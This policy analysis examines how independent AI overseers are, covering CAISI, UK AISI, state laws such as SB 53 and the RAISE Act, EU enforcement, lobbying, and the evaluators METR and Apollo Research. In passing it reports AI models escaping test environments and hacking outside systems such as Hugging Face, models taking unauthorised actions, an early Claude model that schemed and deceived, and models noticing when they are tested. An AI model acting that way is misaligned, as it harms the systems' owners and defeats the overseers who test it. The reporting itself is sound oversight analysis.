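On 12 October The Information, citing unnamed officials, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he told it to stop publishing.

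The Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 8 November describes a looser arrangement, in which officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. Both stories may describe the same change. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

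The best argument for the move is that CAISI had little influence where it was. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department's export order in June, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the model could do. But the decisions came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and CAISI's results seem to have had little effect. Testers who report directly to the president's advisers would at least have a better chance of being heard.

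Closeness to the president might also bring CAISI more money. Kratsios told Congress in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". But his support helps only if the administration requests more money and Congress approves it.

There is no public evidence that officials have changed a test result, but they have controlled who runs CAISI and what it publishes. If CAISI reported informally to the White House, further interference would be harder to trace, because the Commerce Department would still answer to Congress for decisions that White House officials had made. A formal transfer would at least show who was responsible.

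### Relying on the labs for access and staff

OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in early June, days before news of the publication halt. A lab can have good reasons to want a capable government tester, so OpenAI's support is not a sign that CAISI is lenient with it. The lab gets skilled people looking for flaws at public expense, and it can probably predict a technical verdict better than the outcome of an argument among presidential advisers.

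CAISI's dependence on the labs for access is a bigger concern. A lab that dislikes a finding can refuse to submit its next model, so testers have a reason to avoid embarrassing it. CAISI's most critical public reports are about Chinese companies, with which it has no comparable testing agreements to protect. This is consistent with dependence making testers more lenient, but the White House's instructions and the AI Action Plan could also explain it.

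Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered, but none that CAISI did. CAISI may have found fewer flaws, which would be unsurprising with less than a third of UK AISI's staff, or it may have reported them in confidence. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing CAISI's reports.

The labs are also where most people with the right skills have worked. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Kratsios told lawmakers that such experts can easily earn more in private companies, so he wants CAISI to attract them for "tours of duty". Some would presumably return to the industry afterwards, and a tester who expects to apply soon to a lab such as Anthropic may hesitate to embarrass it.

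Federal law already bars officials from taking part in matters that affect a company they own shares in or are negotiating a job with, but it doesn't stop them from thinking about a future employer before negotiations begin. A ban on hiring from labs would be worse, because CAISI's testers would then understand the models less well than the people they were checking. Longer waiting periods before testers could join a company they had examined would address the problem more directly, but would make recruitment harder unless salaries rose.

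### UK AISI and the same five tests

Britain's tester, UK AISI, is also close to the prime minister. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. The institute's move to the Cabinet Office that month brought it closer still. Leung had previously worked at OpenAI, and the institute's interim director came from GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency.

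| Test | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The Commerce Department, with the White House reportedly intervening | The government |
| Who pays it? | Taxpayers, about $15 million a year with the loan | Taxpayers, about $80–90 million a year |
| What can it see? | Unreleased models from five companies, by agreement | Models that labs agree to share |
| What may it publish? | Reports on Chinese models; none on American models since June | Results on American and Chinese models, within limits set by its agreements and ministers |
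| What can it stop? | Nothing | Nothing |

UK AISI does better than CAISI on money and publication. In July 2026, while CAISI was under instructions not to publish, UK AISI released cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its earlier publications had covered only American systems, which a Just Security author criticised as giving China a free pass. Britain has less reason than Washington to protect American labs' reputations, which probably makes it easier for UK AISI to be open. Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has promised the government engineering help, would be a better test of UK AISI's willingness to criticise.

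Its access is no more secure than CAISI's. Anthropic and OpenAI did not give it their new models in September, after its July tests had recorded unauthorised actions by both companies' systems. There is no evidence that those findings were the reason. But a tester that needs a company's permission can't rule out losing access if it publishes unfavourable results.

UK AISI has no power to stop model releases, but it has found other ways to have influence. It shares its findings with regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Transformer. This influence and its freedom to publish both depend on ministers' continued support.

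### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has twice split an agency that both promoted an industry and regulated its safety. The first was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which a 1954 law required to encourage private nuclear power and also to license the reactors and protect the public from them. A strict safety decision could therefore delay the industry the agency was supposed to build.

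The clearest evidence of harm is how the AEC handled unwelcome findings. In 1964 and 1965, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory updated an earlier study of the worst possible reactor accident and estimated that such an accident could kill 45,000 people. The AEC did not publish the work until 1973, under pressure from a freedom of information request. Around 1970, small-scale tests in Idaho raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating reactor core. At hearings that ran into 1973, experts from the AEC's own laboratories questioned its cooling standards, and some testified that headquarters had held back safety reports or discouraged open discussion. The AEC then tightened the standards.

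No commercial reactor accident under the AEC killed members of the public, so this evidence shows weakened safety work more than casualties. Congress abolished the agency in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety in January 1975, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Energy Department, took over research and promotion.

The split didn't immediately change how regulators thought, partly because many of the same people moved to the NRC. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the agency. Operator training and emergency planning improved more after that accident. More recently, critics have complained of the opposite problem, that the regulator has little reason to care whether anyone builds a reactor. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its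 mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), created within the Interior Department in 1982, had a more direct financial conflict of interest. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them for the government, and regulated the safety of their drilling. More drilling brought in more revenue, and stricter safety rules could delay both.

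Some staff at the Minerals Management Service were also too close to the oil industry. The Interior Department's inspector general found in 2008 that employees in the service's royalty programme had taken gifts from oil companies. A 2010 report described an inspector in Louisiana who examined a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it. For years the service left safety management programmes voluntary, as many companies preferred.

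On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. A presidential commission blamed the blowout on mistakes by BP and its contractors, but also concluded that the pursuit of revenue had weakened government oversight. Minerals Management Service rules did not require the pressure test that the rig's crew misread shortly before the explosion. The service had also approved a BP spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico that discussed protecting walruses, although no walruses live there.

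By October 2011 the Interior Department had split the service into separate bodies for revenue, leasing and safety. It also made safety management programmes compulsory. The split removed the financial conflict of interest, but in 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

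### Where the comparison with CAISI fails

CAISI has no power to regulate or approve anything. The AEC could refuse a reactor licence, and the MMS could refuse a drilling permit or shut down a platform, so a conflict of interest could lead either agency to approve something dangerous. Any harm from CAISI's conflicts of interest would come from softening or hiding findings that other people need, so the AEC's unpublished accident study is a closer parallel than its licensing decisions.

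Separation alone would therefore do less for CAISI than it did for nuclear or offshore safety. If CAISI became independent but still needed the labs' permission to test their models, it would see about as much of them as it does now, and nobody would have to act on its advice. It might also lose contact with the export officials who took Anthropic's models off the market, although that contact seems to have given it little influence in June.

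Moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department could also create new conflicts of interest. Transformer reported that some lawmakers had considered moving it to the Energy, State or Defense Department because Commerce's main mission is economic growth. But the Defense Department buys models from the AI labs and has punished one for refusing its terms, and the Energy Department's laboratories work with several of the AI labs on the Genesis Mission. Under a June draft from the House Science Committee (2026), the commerce secretary "may" study making CAISI a separate agency within Commerce. The secretary would lose some control over CAISI if that happened, and could decide not to do the study.

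Separation from an industry doesn't guarantee freedom from politicians either. NRC commissioners have fixed five-year terms, which CAISI's directors lack, yet Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. Fixed terms for CAISI's directors would still make a dismissal more visible and probably more politically damaging than the quiet replacement of Burns.

The draft Great American AI Act, by Obernolte and Trahan, would give CAISI more power and bring it much closer to the conflict that Congress ended in 1974. CAISI would leave NIST but stay in the Commerce Department, and it would license the private bodies that audit frontier labs. Labs would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. CAISI would then decide who may audit an industry that its own department promotes.

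## Has cooperation with Washington been used to avoid other regulators?

Labs have tried to use cooperation with Washington to avoid other regulators, with little success so far. In 2025 OpenAI twice proposed exempting companies that work with federal testers from state rules on frontier models. Congress never enacted the idea, and California and New York accepted only a small part of it. President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without asking the labs to cooperate in return. The European Union, which has less to gain from American labs' success, kept its rules and can now enforce them.

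### OpenAI's two proposals

OpenAI opened the policy section of its March 2025 advice to the White House with preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. It described a tradition of "government receiving learnings and access" from companies, "in exchange for providing the private sector relief". OpenAI sought relief from state AI bills, and its example was SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed the previous September.

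OpenAI wanted the Commerce Department to run this exchange as a single "front door" to the federal government, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". Participating companies would also get an easier path to federal contracts and protection for the information they shared. Less than three months later, Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI and made it the industry's main point of contact in government.

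OpenAI therefore got much of the institution it had described. This is better evidence of a lab's influence than the change of name alone, but it is still not strong, because the administration had its own objections to the old institute and, according to TechTarget, received more than 8,700 submissions on the plan. In its submission, Google asked the administration to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". Just Security found that preemption was a common theme in the submissions it compared. But the labs did not get preemption, which only Congress could grant.

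OpenAI made a similar proposal to California on 11 August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, a successor to the vetoed bill. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they "sign onto a parallel regulatory framework", such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or "enter into a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant US federal government agency". OpenAI already had an agreement with CAISI and had just announced that it would sign the EU code, so under its proposal it would have complied with California's law without doing anything new.

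The EU code was a much more reasonable substitute than the federal agreement. It is voluntary, but companies use it to show that they meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act, and Lehane argued that its requirements resembled many that California was considering. A CAISI agreement gives testers access to models but doesn't oblige a lab to publish anything or fix what the testers find. Under Lehane's wording, a lab would comply by signing the agreement, however badly its models then performed. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the blogger nomadsvagabonds, called the proposal "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that a company picks whichever regulator asks least of it. That seems fair for the federal option but less so for the European one.

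Lehane's best point was that national bodies can run tests "that a state simply cannot do", because they have secret information and national security expertise. But SB 53 required companies to tell the public and the state what they were doing about risks; it didn't require California to test models. CAISI's tests can't replace this disclosure, especially now that CAISI has stopped publishing results on American models.

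### What California and New York enacted

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, presenting it as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, requires such a company to:

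- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, including how far outsiders took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

The law also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. That is little money for a frontier lab, but companies previously faced no legal penalty for breaking a safety framework.

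Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident-reporting rules if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A company that chooses to follow the federal standard breaks California law if it fails to meet it. For example, if a federal agency required reports within 10 days and California accepted that rule, a lab that chose to follow it and reported on day 12 would be in breach, even though California's own deadline is 15 days.

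This is far from what Lehane asked for. Signing a testing agreement with CAISI would probably not count, because the agreement is not a law, regulation or guidance document. The EU code can't count because it isn't federal.

Under another clause, which could matter more, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. For example, if a Pentagon contract barred a lab from reporting an accident on a classified network, the lab could follow the contract. Labs help negotiate these contracts, so a lab and an agency could create a conflict that excuses the lab from a state duty. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this, but it would be hard to spot because most of the military contracts are secret.

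California also dropped a requirement for outside audits. An earlier version of the bill, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, who would have sent a summary of the findings to the attorney general. Under the final law, a company only has to describe how it uses outside assessors. OpenAI lobbied against the bill (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026), but the successive versions don't show who persuaded legislators to remove the audits.

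New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amendments lowered the penalties and replaced a threshold based on computing costs with California's $500 million revenue test, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found that the amended law closely follows SB 53 in many respects.

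The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk explains that it is stricter than California's in some ways. Companies have 72 hours to report most incidents, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, write detailed rules and report each year to the governor and legislature. However, the law gives whistleblowers no new protection.

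Large developers will pay for the new office, which bears on one of the five tests of an overseer's independence. But the state calculates each company's share and can fine any that don't pay, so a lab can't threaten to withhold payment the way it can threaten to withhold a model from CAISI.

| | OpenAI's August 2025 proposal | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible substitute for state rules | EU code or federal safety agreement | Federal law, regulation or guidance | Federal law, regulation or guidance |
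| State duties it replaces | State requirements in general | Incident reporting | Incident reporting |
| What the lab must do | Sign | Meet the federal standard | Meet the federal standard and send the state copies of its reports |
| Must the substitute be as strict? | Only "parallel" or "safety-oriented" | Substantially equivalent or stricter | Substantially equivalent or stricter |

After the final RAISE Act passed, Davis Polk pointed out that no federal standard for reporting such incidents existed yet. Both states' laws had allowed for one.

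### Washington's campaign against state laws

On 11 December 2025, between California's law and New York's, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set several agencies to work:

- The Justice Department was to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be challenging state AI laws in court.
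- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and deny the states that had them part of a federal broadband fund.
- Other agencies were to consider withholding grants from states unless they agreed not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

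Trump also told his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override state AI laws but spare those on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI.

OpenAI proposed relief for companies that gave federal testers access to their models. Trump's order offered relief to every developer, including any that had never given CAISI access to a model, and required nothing in return. If the order had worked, labs would have had one less reason to cooperate with federal testing.

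Trump named only one state law, Colorado's, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems. But he also told the Commerce Department to identify laws that might violate the Constitution by forcing developers to disclose information, a description that could cover SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warned that the New York and California laws "could be prime targets". Hochul still signed the first version of the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and the final version a week after the White House published a framework asking Congress to preempt state laws on "AI development".

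The Senate had already rejected a ten-year suspension of state AI laws in 2025. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed a shorter one in their draft Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). This was a more serious bargain than OpenAI's because the federal checks would have been compulsory. House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

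The two sponsors then narrowed the idea in a bill called the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Those areas cover most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But in November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A lab could not use such a law to avoid a state's stricter rules. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a return to broad preemption less likely.

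Federal agencies have not managed to override state law on their own either. On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted to seek comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to override state law. By late November no court had settled the question.

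Colorado is the best candidate for a case in which federal pressure displaced a state rule. xAI and the Justice Department both challenged its 2024 AI law in court. Before any judge ruled, the legislature replaced the law with one based on giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but Colorado had postponed the law in 2025, before either suit. And the original law addressed unfair treatment of people by automated systems, not the catastrophic risks that CAISI tests for, so the case is weak evidence that labs have accepted federal testing in exchange for relief from state safety rules.

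### Do fifty sets of rules cost much and protect little?

The labs have a reasonable complaint about state regulation. OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety", and counted about 1,000 AI bills moving through state legislatures. Lehane repeated the company's argument that the burden would fall on American developers but not Chinese ones. Safety staff who have to fill in several versions of the same form also have less time to test models.

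For frontier safety, though, the patchwork is still small. The 1,000 bills were proposals covering AI of every kind. California and New York use the same revenue and computing thresholds, require nearly the same framework and define critical incidents in much the same way. Where two rules differ only in strictness, a lab can satisfy both by following the stricter one, so a company that reports ordinary incidents within 72 hours meets both states' deadlines. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years. The best argument for a single national law is that costs would rise much faster if states started to impose contradictory requirements.

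These laws settle questions that voluntary promises left open, such as whether Google DeepMind should have published its safety tests when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day of a model's release, and California's attorney general can sue developers that don't. It is too early to say whether these laws prevent accidents.

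OpenAI has become more supportive of state regulation. In August 2026, it asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. A month earlier, two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Also in August, OpenAI backed a California bill on children's use of chatbots in a letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026). OpenAI would be unlikely to ask for more state regulation if it were only trying to escape it. It may have hoped to repair its reputation after the Hugging Face incident, and it may also have given up on preemption.

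### The European Union

The European Commission is better placed than American officials to act against an American lab, because it would lose less if the lab suffered. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. For Anthropic, whose 2026 revenue is likely to be about $50 billion, the maximum fine would be about $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the most that California can seek for a single violation. Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, the Commission doesn't need a lab's consent to examine a model.

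The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. In Washington, similar disclosures led up to the White House Accord, which has no penalties.

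An investigation might still end without any action. The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers tests on unreleased models. If they are right, the EU would have no power over the kind of accident that prompted its questions. The Commission's distance from American labs also has a drawback, because Europe has AI companies of its own, such as Mistral, and Washington could portray any penalty as protectionism.

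OpenAI has asked the US government for help with foreign regulators. In its March 2025 submission, it asked for American diplomats to "encourage global regulators to adopt pro-growth safety and security policies" and to keep representing American companies in the bodies that write safety standards. In April, Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to the draft code of practice. Lutnick's instructions to CAISI in June included guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

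This pressure didn't stop the EU from finishing the code or gaining its enforcement powers on schedule. OpenAI signed the code that summer, as CIO Dive noted. The company also cited the code as a reason for California to excuse it, so signing was useful partly as an argument against another regulator. But signing also exposed OpenAI to a regulator that can now fine it, which suggests that avoiding oversight wasn't its only aim.

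OpenAI and Anthropic withheld new models from UK AISI in September 2026. If they did so because Washington controls early access, this may be a partial example of cooperation with Washington displacing oversight in Britain, although UK AISI only tests models and does not regulate them.

### Lobbying and election spending

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. It was three-quarters of CAISI's annual funding from Congress. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

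POGO noted that some companies favour more oversight, and one of the three in its total is Anthropic, which supported SB 53. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit that wants more oversight, therefore exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The figures show how much companies care about federal decisions, but not what they asked for or whether they got it.

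AI companies, executives and investors have also funded election groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. These groups can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which opposes most state AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. The early commitments to Leading the Future were about five times Anthropic's donation, but these figures exclude later donations and other groups' funding for the 2026 midterms.

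### How experts think capture happens

Most industry influence happens outside disclosed lobbying and campaign finance. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not contact anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

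| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies argue for their positions directly |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies influence researchers, who influence officials |
| Information management | 9 | Companies shape what officials know |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials defer to people with prestige |
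| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence news coverage |

The numbers count the interviews in which an expert identified a channel, so they measure how widely experts noticed it, not how well it worked. The interviews predate Trump's second term and every event in the preemption fight. Still, the two most common answers fit what came later. OpenAI's letters were open advocacy, and they helped set the agenda by presenting state safety laws as a question of whether America would beat China rather than what the public should know about AI models. Trump justified his December order in similar terms, although he had his own reasons to talk about a race.

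*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, takes a harsher view. It identifies 249 instances of capture mechanisms and finds that the most common arguments used to justify them were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. OpenAI used all three against state laws. But a company can make these arguments honestly, and sometimes correctly, so using them doesn't prove regulatory capture.

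Wei and colleagues use a stricter standard, counting something as capture only if industry influence produces a policy that harms the public interest. Most of their interviewees thought US policy had not been captured in this sense in early 2024, though many worried about how much influence companies had. By this standard, OpenAI's request for an exemption from state law was not capture, because neither Congress nor California granted it. The removal of audits from SB 53 would be a better candidate if someone could show that the labs caused it and that it left the public worse off.

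The experts mostly feared that industry would secure weak rules or none. In public debate about AI, "regulatory capture" more often refers to the opposite danger, that leading companies will support strict rules their smaller rivals can't afford. David Sacks accused Anthropic of this. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, made a similar point about OpenAI's request for a tougher SB 53. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost could become a "moat" around established labs, but he also thought the protections might be necessary.

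The moat argument is weak against SB 53 because start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from most of the law. It would be stronger if California lowered that threshold, or if the new monitoring rules applied to every frontier model developer. Legislators can guard against both dangers by looking at what a rule requires and whom it covers, because a lab's support for a rule is poor evidence of whether the public needs it.

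## How independent are outside evaluators and auditors?

Private evaluators are more independent of government than CAISI or UK AISI, but they depend on the labs for access and cannot stop a release. METR, the best known, takes no fees and has published conclusions that embarrassed a lab. But it works inside a lab only by invitation, and the lab can remove evidence from what METR publishes. Experience in other industries suggests that auditors report more honestly when the companies they examine neither choose nor pay them.

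### METR and Apollo Research

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with about 35 employees, has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, and named METR as an example. By 15 October six METR staff had company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). No outside body chose METR for this work, and no law prevents Anthropic from ending the access.

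METR is funded by donations. It accepts no payment from the labs, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free access to their models and free tokens, the units labs use to charge for model use, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The free tokens METR receives could be worth millions of dollars. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, supported the organisation from which METR grew. It also funded a RAND Corporation programme that recently gave METR $10 million. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. A financial auditor with similar ties might have to withdraw from the audit.

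The financial links are indirect, though, and Gyges offers no evidence that a donor has changed a finding. METR has also publicly criticised Anthropic. In May 2026 it reviewed the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests.

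Gyges's other objections are harder to answer. METR is tiny beside a company with thousands of employees, and it knows that Anthropic can withdraw its access. An earlier METR pilot with several labs shows how depending on companies for access can affect a report. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. A commenter pointed to a footnote in which METR acknowledged that companies could leave the process silently and that it had held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR stood by its conclusions, but readers choosing between the companies' products, or deciding which company to regulate first, would have wanted the comparisons.

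Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, has less access than METR now has at Anthropic and no more power. In 2025 it examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice, trained the model further and released a later version. That may have been the right outcome, but Anthropic alone decided that it had fixed the problem. In early 2026 Apollo received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 shortly before release and gave no formal verdict, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Evaluators may learn less from brief access as models get better at recognising tests.

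### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research is the most detailed study of a frontier lab that any outsider has published. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw information about training that Anthropic normally keeps secret, including the computing power used at each stage and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

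Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's records and on what Anthropic's staff said, but it controlled its own methods and conclusions.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

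The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmark results. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and made the later rise look steeper. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

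In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because an engineer who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, internal access to the scores of unreleased models made it much harder to believe that Anthropic had made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise progressed at its usual rate. An observer using only public models could have argued for that view. METR's own team had not expected a large acceleration.

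METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

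This mattered because Anthropic's safety framework contains an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, and five days later Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Anthropic attributed its decision to declare this to what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The timing suggests that METR's review had some influence, but Anthropic may have been about to make the announcement anyway.

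Either way, Anthropic may have crossed a threshold in mid-July, and the public learned of it almost four months later. That is a long time if models are improving at twice the old rate. An outside evaluator who works for 11 weeks and then writes a report can correct the record, but by then the lab may have trained another model.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The French technology site Clubic had announced in October that Anthropic would be unable to silence its evaluators (Boero, 2026,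 *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), which was true of METR's conclusions but not of most of the facts behind them.

Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is plausible, since details of how a lab trains its models are valuable to rivals, and publishing them could intensify the race that worries METR. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It isn't clear whether that would make the company more or less willing to disclose rapid progress, which attracts investors but also alarms regulators.

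No neutral person decides which redactions are necessary. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, such as shortages of computing power or data, that might slow the acceleration. METR reported finding none that was holding progress back. Whether the acceleration will continue depends largely on such bottlenecks, but readers have only METR's word for this finding, and METR wrote that they must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". In October 2025, by contrast, after seeing an earlier Anthropic risk report with and without redactions, METR judged the redactions justified on balance (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025)).

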